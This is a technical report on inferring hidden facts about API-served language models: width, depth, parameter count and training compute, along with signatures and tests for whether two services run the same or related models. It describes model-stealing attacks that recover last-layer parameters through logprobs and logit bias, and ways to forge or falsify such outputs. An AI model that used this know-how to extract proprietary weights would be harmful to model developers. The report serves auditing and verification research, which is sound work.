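OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the last layer's parameters, up to an unavoidable ambiguity, for $4 on ada and $12 on babbage.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently collected almost 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The singular values of these outputs dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers guessed a width of 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the measured rank. This guess is weaker than the measurement, since many models have widths that are not powers of two, and 4,608, a multiple of 512, lies inside the measured range.

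Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Hiding logprobs is not enough by itself, because a tester who still has logit bias can find how much bias each token needs to become the model's first choice, and so recover the logits from text. Removing logit bias stops this, but customers also use it for legitimate purposes, such as banning unwanted words.

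A provider could also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions filled with faint random noise. A company could use this method to mislead its competitors, but not to make a large model look small.

### From width to parameter count

Width alone is a weak indicator of a model's size. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a width of 2,048, but one has 1.24 billion parameters and the other 30.5 billion. For dense models, a LessWrong post, *Inferring the model dimension of API protected LLMs*, gives the rough rule that the parameter count is 10 × layers × width², so the tester also needs to know the number of layers.

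Token probabilities are a poor guide to a model's depth, because very different networks can produce the same outputs. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, demonstrated this in a toy model of width 64. In one block of parameters below the last layer, 87.5 per cent of the degrees of freedom had no effect on any output. Khilar could also add units to that layer without changing the outputs. Information about depth has to come from another source, such as timing.

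### NightVision

Ellis and colleagues designed their 2026 method, NightVision, for services that return only the chosen token's logprob and offer no logit bias. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that only 23 per cent of those they could reach returned any logprobs. Those services returned between 5 and 20 per token, which is more than NightVision needs. They included those for all the available xAI models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. According to a survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek's documentation also lists up to 20 logprobs per token, and Alibaba's lists up to 5 for some Qwen models.

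Without logit bias, a tester sees a token's probability only when the model outputs that token. NightVision therefore uses prompts that spread probability over many possible next tokens, and repeats each one many times so that a wide range of tokens appears. It then keeps only the prompts and tokens that form a complete table of logprobs, and estimates the table's rank.

The drop in this table is gradual, so the estimate is less exact than the 2024 estimates. Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for 12. The worst errors were between 49 and 64 per cent, possibly because the researchers had not collected enough data. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest sample revealed too few dimensions, so the method underestimated the width.

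Reducing the error takes about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method needs. At the $3 per million input tokens that Chauvin and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, this would cost at least $1.2 million. The widest models tested had a width of 4,096, and wider models need more data. Commercial services would also add noise. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks, the logprobs fluctuated throughout.

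### Depth from response time

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of its answer. In most models, each layer compares every token of the prompt with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples this work. Ellis and colleagues model the time to the first token as

T = β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the width. The constant α covers fixed delays, and β is the time per unit of work. The researchers fit α and β on models of known design, time the target model on prompts of different lengths, insert the estimated width and solve for L.

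In the formula, β accounts for the effect of the provider's equipment on response times. It also depends on numerical precision and on how the provider divides the model among chips. If a provider moved a model to machines twice as fast, a tester who kept the old β would conclude that the model had half as many layers. *Mirage* (2026) points out that the time to the first token also includes queueing time. If a model reasons before it answers, the first visible token may arrive only after the hidden reasoning.

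Ellis and colleagues can correct for different hardware if several models run on the provider's machines, because the tester can then estimate the machines' speed separately. The correction worked about as well between two types of Nvidia chip, the H200 and the A100, as the basic method did on one type. However, the researchers sent one request at a time to machines they controlled and have not tested the timing method in varied serving environments.

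The last step turns width and depth into a parameter count. With the default proportions, which come from Llama 3 8B, the formula is approximately

N = 2 × V × d + 13 × L × d²

where V is the vocabulary size. With the correct inputs, it gives 8.03 billion for Llama 3.1 8B, which is right. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B it gives 3.2 billion, which is close to the active count of 3.4 billion but about a ninth of the total. Ellis and colleagues used a model's real proportions where they had them, an advantage that a tester of a closed model would lack.

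For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were wrong by about 53 per cent on average when the researchers supplied the correct width. With NightVision's own width estimates, the average error in parameter count was about 65 per cent for models of roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. Errors often exceeded 100 per cent for models below 3 billion, because processing the prompt does not account for most of the delay in models that small. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β, because some of their layers use a mechanism whose computation does not grow with the square of the prompt's length.

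Nineteen of the 32 test models have at least 3 billion parameters, and most of those have between 3 and 9 billion. Guessing 5 billion for all 19 would give an average error of 43 per cent, lower than NightVision's 53 per cent. Choosing 5 billion takes hindsight, but the test still covered too narrow a range of sizes to show that NightVision can tell a model with 100 billion parameters from one with a trillion.

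### The elliptical signature

The last layer can also identify a model. A forger can copy the linear pattern behind the softmax bottleneck after learning it from about *d* complete outputs. Finlayson and colleagues presented a stricter pattern, an ellipse, at ICLR 2026.

The ellipse arises because nearly all modern models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. In the toy model, suppose this length is 1, so that a² + b² = 1 and the possible hidden vectors form a circle. The last layer stretches and tilts the circle into an ellipse, and the logits 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.2 lie on it. Doubling all four gives numbers that still fit the linear pattern but are no longer on the ellipse. In a real model, the circle becomes a sphere in thousands of dimensions, and the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with the same number of dimensions.

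To test whether the ellipse identifies a model, Finlayson and colleagues took outputs from several open models and copied each model's linear pattern onto the others' outputs. Every output was still closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced it. The method also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the previous checkpoint, a copy saved slightly earlier in training.

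Forging the signature is hard because it takes many points to determine an ellipse in high dimensions. It takes five points in two dimensions and about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 in *d* dimensions, which is about 8.4 million complete outputs for a model with a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting enough outputs through a service like OpenAI's at September 2025 prices.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
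|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate from much smaller cases to estimate that fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They cannot rule out a shortcut that produces valid outputs without fitting the ellipse. A forger could also save genuine outputs and rearrange them into a conversation that never took place.

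Finlayson and colleagues suggest that developers could deposit their last layer's parameters with a trusted third party, which could settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful answer. The check is weaker if a service returns fewer probabilities than the model's width, because the outputs fall inside a flattened version of the ellipse. An output outside that region must have come from another model, but an output inside it is only weak evidence that this model produced it.

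Further training changes the signature, because any change to the last layer changes the ellipse. The signature can identify an exact version of a model, but showing that one model descends from another requires other tests.

A newer signature needs only the order of the tokens from most to least probable. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, show that a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orderings. They prove that finding a last layer that fits a given set of orderings is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This signature is just as fragile, since a single small training update made every full ordering they tested impossible for the updated model. It also needs long lists. In one test, telling Olmo 3's base model from its post-trained version required the ranking of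 the top 2,481 tokens, while services that return alternatives typically stop at 20.

### When a service returns only text

A tester can't get either signature from a service that returns only text, with no logprobs or logit bias, because both depend on the probabilities or order of tokens the model did not choose. In principle, a tester could estimate the width by counting how often each token appears, but a token must appear about 100 times to estimate its probability to within 10 per cent. Li's factual quiz is the only method in Ellis and colleagues' comparison that works from text alone, and it estimates parameter count but not width or depth.

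Testers can still measure timing, but it is much less useful without the width. Width and depth appear in the timing formula only as a product, so a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 would be as slow as one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048. Leaving aside the vocabulary term, the parameter formula gives the first model 7 billion parameters and the second 3.5 billion. Even a tester who knew the provider's exact hardware could not tell the two apart by timing long prompts.

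## From size and capability to training compute

Laws and treaty proposals often single out AI models by their training compute, with thresholds such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, so for many purposes a size estimate is only a first step. An outsider can estimate compute from size by assuming how much text the model trained on, or from capability by assuming how much compute a model that capable would normally need. Both estimates depend on facts that the model's outputs don't contain. A small model can use more training compute than a large one if it trains on enough text, and two equally capable models can differ greatly in compute if one developer had better data or methods.

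### From size to compute

The rule C = 6 × N × D estimates training compute (C) from the number of active parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Li's factual quiz estimates only the total number of parameters, which it puts between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5, so the tester has to assume what fraction of them is active and how many tokens the model was trained on.

Suppose that GPT-5.5 uses 3 to 10 per cent of its parameters for each token and that it trained on 15 to 50 trillion tokens. OpenAI has published neither figure, but these ranges fit what is known about open models. Kimi K3 uses 3.7 per cent of its parameters for each token, and K2-Horizon uses 6.1 per cent. The training token counts of Kimi K2 and the Qwen3 base model are also within the assumed range.

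| Case | Total parameters | Active share | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.5 trillion | 3% | 45 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Middle | 4.7 trillion | 5.5% | 260 billion | 27 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Highest | 15.1 trillion | 10% | 1.5 trillion | 50 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

The highest result is about 110 times the lowest, and both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ lie between them. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If their errors are independent, and every value in the two assumed ranges is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range narrows to about 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁶. This range is still too wide to show whether GPT-5.5's training compute is above 10²⁶. Even if the total parameter count were known to be exactly 4.7 trillion, the assumptions about active share and tokens would give a range from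 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶.

Kimi K2's real figures are public, so a tester can check the same assumptions against them. Applied to its true total of 1 trillion parameters, the assumptions give a training compute between 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a midpoint of 9 × 10²⁴. The real figure is about 3 × 10²⁴, just above the bottom of the range and a third of the midpoint.

The top of the range for GPT-5.5 may also be too low. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as the usual recommendation, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. If that means 2,000 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, a model with 260 billion active parameters would train on 520 trillion tokens and use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add to this, and would double the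 total if it used as much compute as pretraining.

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute, and some of its entries use the same arithmetic. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it trained GLM-4, a 2024 model, on 10 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI found no parameter count. It used an outside guess of 200 billion parameters and multiplied 6 by 200 billion by 10 trillion to get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GLM-4 were a mixture-of-experts model with a tenth of those parameters active, the estimate would be a tenth as large.

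The entry is labelled "Likely", which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines as accurate to within a factor of 10 in either direction. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Epoch AI later redefined the labels as 90 per cent confidence intervals, according to its *Changelog*. A "Likely" estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ therefore ranges from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is almost as wide as the range for GPT-5.5.

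### Loss and scaling laws

Estimating training compute from a model's capability avoids guessing how many tokens it was trained on. This method relies on models improving fairly predictably with more training compute. The improvement is most regular in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the logprob of "chocolate" and drops the minus sign. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test set, and lower is better.

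Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a well-known one in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers it to 1.86. Because loss changes so little with compute, estimating compute from loss magnifies any error. An error of 0.02 in the loss would change the compute estimate by a factor of almost two.

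The formula's constants depend on the test text and on one group's data and methods, so they do not transfer to other developers. Outsiders can rarely measure the loss anyway, because the formula uses the base model's loss and commercial services offer post-trained models, often without token probabilities. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Kaplan, as Anthropic's chief science officer, can measure the company's base models directly.

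### Benchmarks as a substitute for loss

Anyone can give a model an exam. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) showed how to build scaling laws from published exam results, without training any models. They analysed benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences. Within one family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

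S = a × log₁₀(C) + b

Here S is the ability score, and a and b are constants for that family. Other families have different constants, because some developers get more ability from the same compute.

Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict how well larger models would perform. To estimate compute, a tester turns the formula round:

C = 10^((S − b) / a)

This requires a and b, which nobody outside the company knows for a closed family. The tester must take them from an open family, so the result is the compute that the open family's developer would have needed. Ruan and colleagues use such equivalents to compare models on one scale, with Llama 2 as the reference. A model estimated at "10²⁵ FLOP in Llama 2 equivalents" could have used a tenth of that.

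Epoch AI has used benchmark scores to fill in missing compute figures for some closed models. It fits scores to compute for models where the compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the target's score. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that on GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than chance, and above that accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rises by about 17 points, with much more scatter. At the GPQA slope, a model that scores 5 points above the trend will seem to have used 2.6 times its real compute. Many of the compute figures behind these slopes are themselves estimates, so the fit has errors in both directions.

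A single benchmark also stops being useful when models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. It gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit makes no assumption about compute, which makes the scores useful for studying how capability and compute are related, but estimating a model's compute from its score requires adding an assumption about that relationship.

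Whatever the measure, the inference is sound only if the same amount of training compute produces the same capability in the target as in the calibration models. The models' training data must be comparable, the target must not have learned from a stronger model's answers, and the tester must know how much compute the developer used for reinforcement learning and how much the model uses when it answers.

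### Efficiency gains over time

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from results published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a higher estimate, but one broadly consistent with earlier work.

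Patel and Han measured the gains directly at small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a public text dataset. They then trained models on combinations of design and data and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, and multiplying them gives a 44-fold reduction, or about 1.9-fold a year.

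Estimates that also count post-training and distillation can exceed tenfold a year. Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given capability falls 11-fold each year. The compute saving is harder to estimate because developers usually train small models on more tokens per parameter.

A tester who ignores these gains will overestimate the compute of newer models. If the calibration models are two years older than the target, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 3.5 at Patel and Han's rate, 8 at the rate found by Ho and colleagues, and 28 at the top of their interval.

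On some benchmarks the error could be much larger. Li found a rise in GPQA Diamond scores among models of the same size that works out to about 24 points a year. Denain's slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a year-old calibration would make a new model of the same size seem to have used 100 times as much compute. The two figures come from different sets of models, and some of the rise may reflect longer training, which uses more compute. But Denain also found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 score above the older trend.

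Subtracting a standard yearly gain would not fully solve the problem, because the gain may depend on scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han's runs were about a million times smaller than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. They suspect that their data gains would shrink at that scale, since a large model has room to absorb poor text along with good. They also suspect that better designs matter more than their figure suggests, because these designs make very large runs possible.

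### Data and distillation

If better data accounts for most of the gain in efficiency, two developers using the same training compute and the same design could produce models of quite different ability. Developers keep their data mixes secret, so a tester can't correct for the difference. A developer can also choose data that resembles the benchmarks, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. The tester would then mistake the extra points for a sign of more compute.

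Distillation makes the inference even less reliable. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then trains it on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. The pretraining takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The extra training takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth as much, but it may raise the model's benchmark scores substantially. An estimate based on those scores would attribute to this model compute that was used to train the stronger one. Before trusting the estimate, a tester would need evidence that the model was not distilled, and tests for distillation have their own error rates.

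### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on Epoch's scale, where the best models have been gaining 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap is about 16 months of progress. A tester who assumed that training compute had been growing fourfold a year, a common estimate for leading models, would infer that o3 used about six times as much as GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning did use some compute, but the amount can't be determined from the scores.

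In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how quickly capability improves when base models are equally good, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models, then predicted the capability score from that loss and the release date. At equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models over the same period. About half the pace of progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, and a tester who attributed all of it to pretraining compute would be badly wrong.

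Some of those points come from computation done after training. A reasoning model can score higher by writing out more intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute per answer but leaves training compute unchanged. Epoch's index does not control for this, because it takes the model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, including how long the model reasons, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

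Reinforcement learning, reasoning and longer answers all arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Its separate analysis found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. If these tight limits explain the result, a tester might reduce the distortion by choosing benchmarks with similar limits. But Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task.

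A single correction for the whole industry would not work either. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's did not show a similar acceleration until late 2025. If so, a calibration adjusted to OpenAI's models would have misjudged Anthropic's for more than a year.

### The 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss

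Outsiders had no long record of a leading developer's loss to test such reasoning against until OpenAI published one on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

The base models of 13 models since GPT-3.5 were all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means the probability given to the correct token typically rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent.

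Most of the fall in loss was recent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka regrets that it doesn't show compute. We can still work out what compute estimate an estimator calibrated on the earlier models would have given for the model with a loss of 0.76, but the answer depends on which earlier models it used.

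- Suppose GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. A tenfold increase then lowered the loss by 0.08, so the further fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 would imply 75 times GPT-4's compute.
- Suppose instead that compute grew fourfold a year while the loss fell by 0.022 a year. A fall of 0.15 would represent 6.8 years of growth, or about 13,000 times GPT-4's compute.

Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second calibration implies more than 2 × 10²⁹. A million chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need 20 years to perform that much computation. Anyone making the estimate would have to conclude that the calibration had failed. The first answer, about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is not obviously absurd, so an outsider might well have believed it.

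An estimator using the same record could also see no growth despite a great deal of change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they are almost three years apart. A fixed scaling law would give both about the same pretraining compute. If the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every eight months, GPT-5.2 could have matched GPT-4's loss with about a seventeenth of the compute.

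Several explanations for the break involve different amounts of compute. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, the company applied two years of accumulated research just as it began using a backlog of spare compute, so research need not have suddenly sped up. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain. It fits the timing, since OpenAI's president had described the model released around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. But even if gw is right, the loss can't show how much of the fall came from more compute and how much from better methods.

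Part of the break could also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a worry that the figures do not correct for this. If a new vocabulary covers the same text with 10 per cent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11 per cent even though the model predicts the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would exaggerate their progress on a test made of code. Ivanov corrected for the division into tokens and got about the same main result on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, which counts against Ord's objection, at least for open models.

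Epoch's index of benchmark scores showed no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Someone estimating compute from benchmarks in mid-2026 would therefore have seen steady growth instead of the explosive growth suggested by the loss. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use a long answer, which the loss on single tokens would not capture, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

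### What a compute estimate can support

Comparisons between similar models are safer than absolute figures. If two models come from the same developer and the same period, the constant b in the observational formula is roughly the same for both and cancels out:

log₁₀(C₁ / C₂) = (S₁ − S₂) / a

The tester then needs only the formula's slope. A gap of 12 points on GPQA Diamond would suggest a tenfold difference in compute, and even if that factor was wrong, the ranking would probably be right. The comparison works only if the two models had similar post-training and used similar amounts of compute to answer. Even for GPT-4o and o3, which share a developer, the formula would overestimate the difference in pretraining compute because o3's reinforcement learning also raised its score.

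Capability alone does not give a firm lower bound on training compute. The public training run that reached a given score with the least compute shows that this amount is enough, but a developer with better methods might have needed less. A bound based on size is easier to defend because factual recall per parameter has hardly changed over time. Nikolić's lower bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is 433 billion parameters. If at least 3 per cent of them are active and the model trained on at least 15 trillion tokens, its pretraining took at least 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This bound is only as reliable as those two assumptions, and it is too low to show that the model passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

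A regulator can still use an estimate to ask specific questions. Suppose a developer declares that a model like GPT-5.5 used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model has 4.7 trillion parameters and uses at least 3 per cent of them for each token, the declaration can be true only if the model was trained on fewer than 12 trillion tokens. The regulator could ask the developer for the active parameter count, the number of tokens and the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and check the answers against training records.

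## Testing whether two models are the same or related by descent

A developer who starts from another model's weights can skip most of the training compute. To find out whether this happened, a tester has to compare two models, and can test whether they are the same, meaning that both services run the same weights, or whether they are related by descent.

Suppose that one weight in the original model is 0.8137. Three common changes might alter it as follows.

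| New model | New value | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.8152 | Trained the original a little more on new examples |
| Quantised | 0.81 | Rounded every weight to make the model cheaper to run |
| Merged | 0.8025 | Averaged the original with a similar model, whose weight was 0.7913 |

None of the new models is identical to the original, but all three descend from it. An identity test should detect changes this small, while a descent test should still detect the relationship despite them, because anyone who copies a model can make such changes with little effort. The merged model has two parents, so a test that reports only the most similar one will miss the other.

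Leading services return too few token probabilities for the elliptical signature, so testers mostly have to work from text.

### Comparing samples from two services

Because models choose tokens at random, two identical copies of a model can answer the same prompt differently. The tester therefore has to compare the distributions of their answers, which statisticians call two-sample testing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to commercial services in 2025 and called it model equality testing. Their method has four steps.

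1. The tester runs the published weights on a trusted machine as a reference.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and to the service, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each.
3. A formula measures whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than answers from different sources do.
4. The tester shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" many times and recalculates. If both sources run the same model, the labels mean nothing, and the real result should look like the shuffled ones.

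Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (paid interfaces to a model) for Meta's Llama models and, Li reports, found that 11 departed from Meta's weights. At a 5 per cent significance level, chance would explain only one or two of these differences. In trials with deliberate alterations, the test had a median detection rate of about 77 per cent.

A positive result shows that something about the service differs from the reference. The provider may have swapped the model, but it may also have quantised the weights or changed how its software chooses tokens. A negative result is weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues found that tests on text fail to detect quantisation about half the time.

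LLMmap, a 2025 tool by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, identifies an unknown model from a list of known ones. It sends eight carefully designed queries and uses a trained classifier to match the replies to a model on the list. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time across 42 model versions. Sending eight queries costs very little, but a provider could learn to recognise them and answer them with the genuine model while using a cheaper one for all other queries.

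### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses ordinary questions, which are harder for a provider to single out. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, models strongly favour certain numbers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53. GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks, including random letters, favourite colours and coin flips, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This made 40 combinations of task and language, with up to 30 answers for each. The whole study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

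To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions of answers, P and Q:

JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

Here M is the average of the two distributions, and H is entropy, the unpredictability of an answer in bits. The result is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose one model always answers 42, while another answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time. Their entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The average distribution has a 75 per cent chance of 42 and a 25 per cent chance of 37, so its entropy is 0.81 and the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

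Averaged over all the tasks, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. A tester accepts a provider's claim if the distance is below a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors.

| Combinations used | Answers needed | Equal error rate |
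|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

If 1 provider in 10 had swapped the model, about 59 per cent of the providers that failed a check with all 40 combinations would actually have swapped it. A failed check is therefore enough to justify a closer look at a provider, but not to accuse it.

These error rates come from comparing a service with itself. A customer will usually compare a service with a reference that runs elsewhere. The same model at two providers had a median distance of 0.227, and in 10 of 34 such comparisons the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. The typical distance between distinct models is 0.463, so Bruckner overstates the result by describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The study also excludes models that must reason before answering,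 which rules out GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

The same distances contain some information about descent. Bruckner guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. Cogito v2.1, whose developer started from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, a documented Llama descendant, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama because heavy post-training had erased the evidence of its origin.

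Bruckner found a close match between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent. Even a perfect match would not prove that the two models share the same weights, since different weights can give the same answers to 40 simple questions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which identifies models inside coding agents, states more generally that behavioural evidence cannot establish this.

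A test can also accidentally measure something other than the weights. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) compares how many tokens two services report for the same prompts. The count depends on how a service divides text into tokens and what it adds to each request. The comparison worked perfectly as a test of model family on the development data. On new data, with the threshold fixed, the researchers could apply it to only half of the cases, and among those it detected only half of the related pairs. Counts can match because unrelated developers use the same tokeniser, and they can differ because related models are served through different software.

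### Agreement beyond that of unrelated models

A descendant should agree with its ancestor unusually often, but even unrelated competent models often agree. For example, nearly all of them continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A 2025 provenance test by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena accounts for this by using a control set of unrelated models.

The tester gives the same random prompts to the suspect model, its supposed ancestor and a set of control models, and records each model's next token. The tester then calculates how often the suspect's tokens match those of the ancestor and of each control. The null hypothesis is that the suspect matches the ancestor no more often than it matches the most similar control. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the ancestor only if the results reject this hypothesis at a chosen significance level.

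Suppose the suspect and the ancestor agree on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest of 20 controls agrees with the suspect on 540. The difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, or 3.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 7,000 tests. With 20 controls, a cautious tester would require each comparison to be significant at 0.05 / 20, or 1 in 400, and this one easily is.

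Nikolić and colleagues found 80 to 90 per cent of the descendants in two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, and 90 to 95 per cent of their positive results were correct. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about accuracy on models with hundreds of billions.

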